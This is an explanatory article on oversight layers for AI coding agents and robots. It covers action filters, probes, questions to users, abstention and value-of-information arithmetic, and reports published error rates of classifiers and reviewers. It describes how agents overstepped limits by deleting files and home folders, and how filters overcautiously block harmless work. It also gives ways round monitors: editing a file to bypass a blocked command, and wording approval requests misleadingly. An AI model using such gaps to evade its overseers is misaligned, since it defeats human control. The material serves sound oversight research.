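# Oversight layers that seek information instead of only blocking actions

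## What does an oversight layer do, and what does seeking information add?

An oversight layer is a component that examines each action an AI agent proposes and decides what happens to it before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. A robot is also an agent, with its motors as the tools. Most software agents are built around a language model and act through tool calls. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that a tool call names a tool, such as "send e-mail", and supplies its arguments. The call is only text until another program carries it out, so an oversight layer can step in before then.

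The simplest layers are action filters, which allow an action, block it or replace it with a safe one. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, explains why a monitor that can only allow or block actions is limited. Whether an action is authorized often depends on where the data behind it came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. Because the monitor must still decide immediately, it tends either to block legitimate work or to let attacks through. Making it stricter or laxer reduces one error but increases the other. A layer that can gather more information before it decides may be able to reduce both, though gathering it takes extra work.

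### Five responses to one proposal

Suppose a researcher runs short of disk space on a machine she shares with her lab and asks a coding agent to free some up. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one named `old_runs` that nobody has opened for months, and proposes a command to delete it. The folder may only duplicate results stored on the lab's backup server, or it may hold the only copy of her colleague Jonas's measurements. The command bypasses the recycle bin, so a mistake would be permanent.

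The layer can allow the command. This frees disk space within seconds and delays nobody, but if this was the only copy of the measurements, they are gone. Allowing a command does harm only when the layer is wrong, and how much harm depends on whether someone can undo the damage. Nobody can undo the deletion of an only copy, but most actions are reversible. In a sample of about a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, although a model made that judgment and saw each call in isolation.

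If the layer blocks the command instead, the data are safe but the disk is still full. The agent keeps working and may find a better solution, such as compressing the folder. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a filter for the company's coding agent, a mistaken block only makes the agent retry once, after which it usually finds another path. But if `old_runs` is the only folder big enough to matter, the block prevents the agent from completing the task. The same thing will happen next week, because nobody will have learned anything about the folder.

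A probe is a step taken to learn a fact from the environment. Here the layer holds the command and compares the files in `old_runs` with those on the backup server. This takes time and computation, and the layer needs access to both places. A probe should also leave the environment unchanged. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its checking component only tools that read, so a check cannot change the state of the task. Robots cannot always limit themselves to reading. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) tested one that works out where it is by bumping into walls. Reading more also exposes the layer to a greater risk of prompt injection, an attack in which a file or web page contains planted instructions meant to hijack any AI system that reads it.

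A query puts a question to a person: "The files in `old_runs` belong to Jonas and have no backup. Delete them anyway?" This takes that person's time and attention, and the agent loses the work it could have done while waiting for a reply. Needless questions also make the answers to later ones less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex.

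Finally, the layer can abstain, which means ending the task or handing it back without taking the disputed action. The researcher gets a note that some space is free and that `old_runs` is untouched, with the reason. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) adds this option to an agent's instructions, which require it to quit if it needs more information to act carefully and safely. The drawback is that the task is unfinished and whoever takes it over has to do the remaining work. Abstaining resembles blocking but ends the agent's attempts, whereas a block forbids one command and leaves the agent free to try another, perhaps deleting the same files one at a time.

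Existing systems each offer some of these responses. The layer in *No Decision Without a Record* can allow an action, deny it or require a person's approval, and the guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) similarly executes, asks or refuses. *ElephantBroker* (2026) adds a "require evidence" verdict, which suspends the action until the agent has supplied proof. This is close to a probe, except that the agent gathers the evidence.

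Probes and queries only postpone the layer's decision to allow the action, block it or abstain. Until it decides, the layer has to keep the action from taking effect. *Kairos* does this with a staging area, where the monitor holds the effect while the agent keeps running on a provisional state that the system may later discard.

### What the layer may be unsure of

Whether to look or to ask depends on what is missing, and four different things can be.

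The state of the world is the most straightforward to check. A probe can look at the backup server to see whether it has a copy of `old_runs`, which is more reliable than anyone's memory.

The layer may also be unsure what the action will do. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty about the current state, which limited sensors can hide, from uncertainty about which of several possible outcomes an action will have. Agents sometimes misjudge what their actions will do. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports on an agent that was rebuilding a testing environment. It mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders and followed them into the live working files. It deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes, and the damage to the project's repository made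 the file history unrecoverable as well. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a similar mistake, in which GPT-5.6 tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead.

Probes would have helped in both cases. Before a command runs, a layer can list every file the command would touch, or print the path that a variable currently stands for. Often, what seems to be uncertainty about effects is uncertainty about the current state, which nobody thought to check. Some of it is chance, though. A colleague may save a new file into `old_runs` a second before the deletion, and no earlier probe would have shown it. A gentler action, such as moving the folder instead of deleting it, is the better precaution in that case.

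Probes can narrow down what a user wants, but they cannot settle a preference that the user has never stated. "Free up some space" might cover temporary files only, or everything untouched since last year, and no server holds the answer. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of exchanges between agents and users, has the example of a user who wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" after buying several. The order history shows the candidates, but the user has to pick one. Similarly, in an incident in Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

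That leaves the rules, which are partly recorded. If lab policy forbids deleting a colleague's data, the layer can read the policy and look up the owner. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against formally stated policies, notes that permission can depend on the state of the database, on earlier actions or on a prior authorization. A system can keep records of all of these. But some rules require a person's approval, which the layer cannot get by reading. Others are vague about who may decide. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* goes to a person when the chain of authorization is unclear or when someone has merely passed the authority along. The right person to ask may not be the user. The researcher can say what she wants done with `old_runs`, but she cannot consent on Jonas's behalf.

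A filter that doesn't ask questions seems to struggle most with judging consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said authorized the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code changes) does not by itself authorize overwriting the project's history. The test set had only 52 real cases, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

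Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, by where the relevant information lay. It was in the world, a category that includes policy constraints, in 89.1 percent of steps and with the user in 10.9 percent. The proportion surely varies by setting, since a customer service desk keeps nearly everything in a database, and counting steps doesn't measure which kind of missing information does the most harm. Still, a layer that can learn only by asking people will often ask them for things it could have looked up. One agent in the study asked a customer for a ticket number that its own tools could retrieve. Another looked up the reservation and the available flights but never asked what the customer meant by "later", and booked the wrong flight.

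A single confidence score doesn't show this difference. In an example from Matsnev (2026), *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, a shopping agent reports low confidence. If the reason is that many products look alike, the agent should proceed carefully. If the request was just "find me a shirt", with no size or color, it should ask for those details. Matsnev therefore has the agent report one number for its confidence in the action and another for its doubt about the request.

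### Belief and calibration

To choose among the responses, a layer needs to estimate how likely each possibility is. This estimate is called a belief, which is a probability distribution over the facts that the decision-maker cannot observe directly. It lists the possibilities and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. For the folder, the list might contain "full copy elsewhere", "partial copy" and "no copy". For a robot, it contains the places where the robot might be. A probe or an answer changes the weights.

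Blocking an action does not reduce uncertainty, which can be a problem for robots. Vahs and colleagues point out that a robot too unsure of its own position can neither certify that it has reached its goal nor guarantee that it will remain safe. Forbidding risky moves is then not enough, because the robot must reduce its uncertainty before it can tell which moves are risky.

An oversight layer's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the stated events occur. Suppose a layer puts the chance of another copy at 80 percent for a set of deletions. If another copy turns up in about 80 percent of them, the layer is well calibrated on such cases. If one turns up in only 60 percent, the layer is overconfident, and it will skip probes it should have made because the answer already seemed clear. Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident in this way. Calibration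 alone is not enough, because a layer that gave every folder the machine's average chance of having another copy would be well calibrated but unable to tell a safe deletion from a disastrous one.

### Who does the looking

In much of the research on seeking information, the agent itself does the seeking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the agent ask its user a question only if the expected improvement in the outcome is worth the user's effort, so higher stakes justify more questions. Matsnev and Li and colleagues also have the agent do the asking. Deployed agents already do some of this. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic calls such stops an important kind of oversight, but acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. But *LHAW* (2026), which removes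 details from long tasks to see how agents cope, finds that current agents lack robust ways of recognizing that information is missing.

An agent and a separate layer could run the same check on `old_runs`, but it matters for oversight which one does, mainly because they have different triggers. An agent asks when it has a doubt. The agent that followed the Windows junctions had mistaken them for ordinary folders, so it had no particular reason to ask about them. A separate layer can check every permanent deletion, however confident the agent is.

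The agent also has an incentive to get approval. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a reviewer that OpenAI placed alongside its coding agent Codex. They write that the main agent is optimized to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. The same pressure could affect how an agent words its questions. An agent trying to free disk space might ask "OK to remove stale files?", which is much easier to approve than a question that mentions Jonas.

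If the agent reports that `old_runs` has a backup, that evidence comes from the party under review. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from its classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, mainly to defend against prompt injection. As a result, the classifier has no way to distinguish a job number the agent got from a query from one it made up. A layer that could run its own checks could verify the number independently. The reviewer in Codex can do this, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation states that it rarely does.

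Separating the layer from the agent also has drawbacks. After an hour in the project, the agent may have seen that a script can regenerate `old_runs` in minutes, while the layer has to find this out again or decide without knowing it. If the two run on similar models, they may both misread a link in the same way. The layer also can't judge what it doesn't see. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer sees only requests to act outside the sandbox, the closed-off area where the agent works freely, so a model hiding its intent could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless.

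## How do action filters work, and what do they lose by only blocking?

An action filter scores how dangerous each action an agent proposes is, and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. Filters differ mainly in where the score comes from. It can come from competing hypotheses about the world, disagreement among predictive models, or a language model that reads the proposed command. Even a filter that receives every proposed action must judge it with the information it already has.

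### Bounding harm across hypotheses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, asked how to limit the risk of an action when the correct theory of the world is unknown. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions works if most of them agree with that member, but if most disagree, the committee may approve something disastrous. Using the highest prediction of harm is safe, because the correct member's prediction can't exceed it. But a large committee will nearly always include someone who expects a catastrophe, so the guardrail has to discount implausible theories.

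It does this with Bayesian probability. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. The result is its posterior probability. Each theory also supplies its own estimate of the chance that the proposed action causes harm. Here are some invented numbers for `old_runs`, the folder of possibly unique measurements that a coding agent wants to delete:

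| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if deleted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy elsewhere | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Partial copy | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| No copy | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.226, so a filter that rejects actions with an average risk above 0.3 would allow the deletion. One guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose picks the theory with the largest product, here the partial copy, and uses the chance of harm under that theory. That chance is 0.60, so the guardrail rejects the deletion. They prove that if the data are independent draws from one fixed source, this estimate will eventually stop falling below the true risk. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can only have a larger product if the chance of harm under it is higher. The proof doesn't establish how much data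 is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

For dependent data, they use a shortlist of plausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest chance of harm under any theory on the shortlist. With α at 0.05, all three theories about the folder stay on the shortlist, and the estimate is 0.99. At 0.15, "no copy" drops out and the estimate is 0.60. At 0.5, only "full copy" remains, the estimate falls to 0.01, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

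This version has a guarantee that holds at every step. If δ is the acceptable probability of error, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. In that case, if α is smaller than that product, the true theory is always on the shortlist, so the estimate is never below the true risk. Choosing α is difficult because nobody can know the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. A guardrail that considers very many theories must also give most of them tiny priors, which pushes a safe α toward zero and the shortlist toward including every theory.

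They tested these guardrails on an "exploding bandit", a simulated gambling machine on which an agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has known features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The agent learns about the list from its rewards, but a reward above a set limit blows up the machine and ends the episode. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Across 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near zero rejected almost everything, which prevented most explosions but also most of the reward. With α near one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a filter that uses the average risk, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse, so this small test showed no clear advantage for the more complex guardrails.

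A limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10 percent per action. Twenty-five actions at that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion.

Such a guardrail is attractive because it needs neither dangerous experiments nor an answer from anyone. But the agent in the bandit learns only from the arms it pulls. It can still learn something about a rejected arm from other arms with the same features, but if the guardrail rejects all ten, the episode ends with the agent's belief unchanged. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help.

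### Treating disagreement as danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a filter for robots that work from camera images. It measures uncertainty by how much neural networks disagree, because such a robot has no list of theories to weigh. UNISafe relies on a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change it. World models can make false predictions in situations unlike their training data. In one example, a simulated car drives into a danger zone that was missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot. A filter that relies on this prediction will approve the drive.

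UNISafe therefore adds several networks that each predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to be similar in situations like those in the training data and to diverge elsewhere. UNISafe measures this disagreement after subtracting the randomness that each network predicts, so a familiar event isn't flagged just because it is noisy. It uses held-out recordings to set a threshold that familiar behavior rarely exceeds, and treats anything above that threshold as a failure, just like a collision.

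The filter also has to look ahead, because failure can become unavoidable well before the robot hits anything. By practicing inside the world model, the filter learns how close the robot would come to failure from each state, even if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If the proposed action leads to a state where that margin is too small, a fallback policy takes over and steers the robot back toward safe, familiar states.

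Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. From 1,000 random starting positions, the arm failed 41 percent of the time without a filter, 30 percent with a filter that recognized only known failures, and 20 percent with UNISafe. Compared with no filter, UNISafe raised successes from 58 to 72 percent, but it overrode about 38 percent of actions, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 percent. A cruder version that also counted noise as uncertainty reduced failures to 18 percent but left 28 percent of attempts unfinished.

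Filters of this kind are very fast. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) ran UNISafe on a real robot arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The arm chose a new action 15 times a second, and the filter took about 17 milliseconds per step. A person would not have had time to answer a question before the tomato landed.

Disagreement is only a proxy for ignorance, though, and Cao and Bansal found that it can be too low or too high. They drove a simulated car onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned from the same data and made much the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. In a simulated robot-arm task, they created a mismatch by changing the model's time step or delaying its camera images. UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters they compared, but it classed so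 many states as unfamiliar that the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Some of those states were presumably harmless, but a filter that always retreats from unfamiliar states can't find out which ones.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the cameras then show, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. This makes good use of evidence that arrives anyway, but unlike some filters that plan over a robot's belief, it doesn't act to get more. Seo and colleagues suggest as future work that a robot could use its uncertainty to decide where to explore, instead of treating it as a reason to retreat.

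### Reviewers of coding agents

Most actions in Claude Code's auto mode run without review. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project go through automatically. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that Anthropic gives more than twenty rules on what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or disabling logs.

The classifier works in two stages. First, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer without any reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs. If not, the model considers the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and may clear the action after all. Anthropic published these error rates:

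| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95 percent of the wrongful blocks but more than doubles the misses. Because it can overturn a block but never add one, it cannot add wrongful blocks or reduce misses. The 17 percent miss rate is also uncertain, since it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9 to 30 percent.

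More recent tests look better. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic misbehavior, and that improvements reduced the classifier's miss rate from 12 to 7 percent, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier also blocked far more planted dangerous commands than people did. Still, Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

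When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running unattended, the process ends instead.

Some actions need only a filter. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies" that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party. Organizations can add their own. No fact about the server or answer from the user would change these decisions, so a probe or query would only waste time and give an attacker something to manipulate.

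OpenAI's Auto-review covers fewer actions because it only considers requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give what they call an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of those 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

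They measure safety by recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denies. Recall was 90.3 percent on synthetic cases of overeager behavior, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It was 99.3 percent on prompt injections that try to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2 percent when attacks that delete or tamper with data are included. They say most of the additional misses were not very serious. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark, the reviewer caught 96.1 percent, but it only had to reject any one action in a sequence.

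The rate of wrongful blocks is harder to measure. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved. If those users sometimes approved requests without reading them, a few of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

All of these rates depend on the mix of cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster full of similarly named jobs. The classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe actions it evaluated and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. Counting file edits, which skip the classifier, auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the unsafe actions. The test used an early version with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers warn against comparing its results with Anthropic's 17 percent, which comes from ordinary work. In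 both tests, the classifier had trouble determining how far a user's request extended.

### Why stricter settings cost more blocks

Suppose a filter receives exactly the same input in a group of cases, some safe and some dangerous. It can block them all, including every safe one, or allow them all and miss every dangerous one. If it blocks 70 percent of them at random, it wrongly blocks 70 percent of the safe cases and misses 30 percent of the dangerous ones. Within this group, the two error rates always add up to 100 percent. Changing the threshold or using a smarter model can't lower that total, because nothing in the input distinguishes the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

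Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove a related result for robots. They sort recorded situations and actions into cells of similar ones and consider filters that make one decision per cell. To miss no recorded hazard, a filter must refuse every action in any cell that contains one, including the safe actions. The share of safe actions that fall in those cells is therefore the lowest possible rate of wrongful refusals for such a filter. A trained classifier can draw finer distinctions within a cell, but it can't separate cases that its inputs don't distinguish.

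In their experiment, a ball rolls through a maze with a block at a random spot. The block appears in the camera images but not in the world model's latent state. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter that used this latent state treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

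Making the filter stricter made it refuse more safe actions. It refused 4 percent of them when set to accept at most 20 percent of hazards, 30 percent when the limit was 2 percent, and 67 percent when the limit was 0.2 percent. A separate network, trained on the same images to predict safety, kept track of the block. When the filter used that network's latent state, it refused 4, 16 and 28 percent of safe actions at the same three limits. A filter can therefore avoid part of the trade-off by making better use of what its sensors record, but it cannot recover information they never recorded.

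For coding agents, the missing fact is often what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file, the Makefile, so the same command removes only the build folder in one project but the source code and its history in another. They created 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command.

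An approver that read only the command let harm through in 44.1 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 52.0 percent of the safe twins. When it could also read the whole dialogue with the agent, harm fell to 17.6 percent but wrongful blocks rose to 61.8 percent. Claude Code's auto mode, run with an OpenAI model as the classifier, blocked only 3.9 percent of the safe twins but let harm through in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks. When the first approver received a record of what the command had done in a sandbox, harm fell to 7.8 percent and wrongful blocks to 1.0 percent.

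Clearer rules would still improve many filters before missing facts became their main limit. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 "decision models", which return probabilities for a list of questions without writing any text. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing a filter of this kind. With one-sentence rules, one model, Jev 1.14, detected 89.3 percent of rule violations and interrupted 30.6 percent of 252 harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples clarified what the rules covered, and the model then detected 98.2 percent of violations and interrupted 4.8 percent of harmless actions. It took a median of 120 milliseconds and cost 46 cents per thousand requests, far cheaper than most ways of gathering information.

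But these scores exclude cases that nobody could label from the tool call alone, such as a push whose label depends on whether it goes to the project's own repository. Better rules would help least in those cases. Beno also cut 20 very long actions down to their first 16 kilobytes, and recall fell from 100 percent to 65.2 percent for each of ten models, a loss that a better model could not have prevented because the text it needed was missing.

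A filter that lacks the facts it needs can still be more cautious when the stakes are higher. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in auto mode, which missed 88.1 percent of unsafe actions on low-impact targets and 74.7 percent on high-impact ones such as production systems. Wrongful blocks rose from 9.2 percent on low-impact targets to 34.8 percent on high-impact ones. Accepting more wrongful blocks is sensible where a mistake would be worse, but this was a large increase for a modest reduction in missed unsafe actions.

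### The fact in dispute after a block

After the filter blocks the deletion of `old_runs`, the chance that a full copy exists is still 0.70, since a block produces no observation. This often doesn't matter, because the task has another solution that doesn't depend on the disputed fact. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven denials.

A block is also weak evidence that an action was dangerous. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's published rates, auto mode would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. The real proportion of dangerous actions is unknown, but if it is low, most blocks are probably wrong, and the blocks don't show which. OpenAI tells its agent that a review timing out doesn't prove the action is unsafe, and much the same caution applies to a denial.

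The fallback rules don't resolve the uncertainty either, because they are triggered by the number of blocked actions. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can then approve a denied action for one retry, although the reviewer may deny it again. In Claude Code, the user goes back to approving commands by hand. In both systems the filter in effect becomes a query to the user, but only after several failed attempts, and without anyone having checked whether the backup exists.

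The agent may reach a blocked result by another path. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the user asked to cancel a job for ticket 4812. Auto mode blocks a command that would cancel job 4819, but allows an edit that deletes the same job from `jobs.json`, because edits inside the project don't go to the classifier. Extending the classifier to file edits would close that gap, but the classifier would still have to decide whether "my stale job" covers job 4819.

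## When is it worth finding out before deciding?

Checking `old_runs` against the backup server wastes effort if the layer would make the same decision whatever it found. Decision theorists measure the benefit of finding out as the value of information (VoI), which is how much the expected outcome improves when a decision-maker learns something before choosing.

*Value of Information: Sensitivity Analysis and Research Design in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) credits Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with first setting out the idea of value of information in detail, in 1961. Later authors also cite a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Earlier versions of his argument exist. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes one in an unpublished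 note that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) discusses another in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Health economists now use value of information to judge whether another study is worth funding, and an oversight layer faces the same choice on a much smaller scale when it decides whether to find out more before acting.

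### The definition

The calculation needs a belief b, which gives a probability b(s) to each possible state of the world s. It also needs a utility U(a, s), a number for how good it would be to take action a in state s. If the layer has to decide now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(s) × U(a, s), summing over all states s.

The sum is the average outcome of one action, and the maximum selects the action with the best average.

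Suppose the layer can first get an answer to a question q, either from a person or through a probe. Each possible answer y would change the belief from b to a new belief, b_y. Since the layer can't know in advance which answer it will get, it weights the value of each new belief by the probability of that answer, P(y). The value of information is the improvement over deciding now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b), summing over all answers y.

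A question q with cost c is worth asking only when VoI(q) is greater than c. When there are several candidate questions, Dong and colleagues pick the one with the largest VoI minus cost, and stop asking when that difference isn't positive for any of them. They use a language model to estimate the quantities, but the rule doesn't depend on how they are estimated. The cost has to be in the same units as the utilities, so somebody must decide how much disk space a minute of Jonas's time is worth.

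*Perfect information* means knowing the true state with certainty. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* gives the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal whether stock prices will rise or fall. The clairvoyant is worth consulting only if the buyer expects to earn more than $100 by using the answer. As Jackson and colleagues point out, no other information can be worth more than perfect information. If even a perfect check wouldn't be worth running, the layer can skip the imperfect ones.

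### Pricing a check on the folder

Suppose deleting data nobody needs has a value of 1, deleting needed data has a value of −100, and blocking has a value of 0. Let p be the probability that the data in `old_runs` are needed. Allowing the deletion has an expected value of (1 − p) − 100p, or 1 − 101p, which is positive only when p is below 1/101, just under 1 percent. Without more information, the layer should block the deletion at any higher p.

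With a perfect check, the layer deletes the data if they are unneeded and blocks the deletion otherwise, for an expected value of 1 − p. When p is below 1/101, the layer would have allowed the deletion without a check, so checking prevents losses and is worth (1 − p) − (1 − 101p), or 100p. When p is above 1/101, the layer would have blocked the deletion, so checking lets useful work go ahead and is worth 1 − p. The value of checking peaks at about 0.99, when p is 1/101.

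If a perfect check costs 0.1, it is worth doing whenever the probability p that a proposal is dangerous is between 0.001 and 0.9. A pure filter blocks about 99 percent of that range. Most real proposals presumably have a p close to zero, though, so it would block a much smaller share of them. If 10 in 10,000 proposals are dangerous and the layer can't tell them apart, p is 0.001 for every proposal, and the expected benefit of a check exactly equals its cost. The layer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of each proposal's risk to decide which ones to check.

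Real checks make mistakes. If a check is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the data are needed, and p is 0.05, it reports "not needed" in 90.5 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). After that report, the probability that the data are needed falls to 0.0025/0.905, or about 0.003, so the layer deletes them. After a report of "needed", the probability rises to 0.5, so the layer blocks the deletion. The expected value is 0.9025 × 1 − 0.0025 × 100, or about 0.65. Blocking without a check is worth 0, so the check is worth about 0.65 before subtracting the resources it uses.

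| Probability that the data are needed | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check | Value of a 95% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Allow | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.005 | Allow | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | Block | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 0.226 | Block | 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Block | 0.05 | 0 |

The fourth row uses the average risk from the earlier example with three theories about the folder. At that risk, the 95 percent check is useless because even a "not needed" report leaves p at about 0.015, still too high to allow the deletion.

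Doctors face the same limits when they decide whether to test a patient. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. Below the lower one, the doctor wouldn't treat even after a positive test, and above the upper one, the doctor would treat even after a negative test. For the 95 percent check on the folder, the corresponding limits are about 0.0005 and 0.16. If we deduct 0.1 for running the check, they narrow to about 0.0016 and 0.14. A perfect check with the same deduction is worth running up to a probability of 0.9, because a more reliable check can clear actions that look more suspicious.

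A check's value also depends on which mistakes it makes. *DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026), a framework for choosing medical tests, derives how much a small improvement in each error rate is worth. Applying this to the folder at p = 0.05 shows that recognizing one more percentage point of the needed data adds 0.05 to the check's value, while recognizing one more point of the unneeded data adds only 0.0095. A check that recognizes 99 percent of needed data but only 80 percent of unneeded data is worth 0.71, more than the 95 percent check, even though it is right only 81 percent of the time.

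The layer can also use VoI to choose between a probe and a query. Suppose the data are needed only if there is no other copy and Jonas still wants them. These conditions are independent, with probabilities of 50 and 10 percent, so p is again 0.05. A reliable look at the server is worth 0.5, because half the time the layer finds a copy and can delete the folder. A reliable answer from Jonas is worth 0.9. If we subtract 0.1 for the probe and 0.6 for interrupting Jonas, the probe has the higher net value, 0.4 compared with 0.3. If we subtract only 0.3 for interrupting him, the layer should ask him.

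A good alternative to the disputed action makes all of these checks less valuable. If the agent could compress the folder for 0.9 of the benefit and no risk, a perfect check at p = 0.05 would be worth only 0.095, slightly less than the 0.1 deducted for running it. The oversight layer should then block the deletion and let the agent find the alternative. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking also often adds nothing when a user can easily correct a mistake afterward.

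### What happens when the stakes rise

A check can make the layer more useful but less safe than a filter. In 10,000 proposals like the one at p = 0.05, the 95 percent check would lead to 9,025 harmless deletions and 25 harmful ones. A filter that blocked all 10,000 would prevent every harmful deletion but free no space. Under the utilities used here, the check is the better choice. Anyone who disagrees must believe that losing needed data does more than 100 units of harm, and should raise that number.

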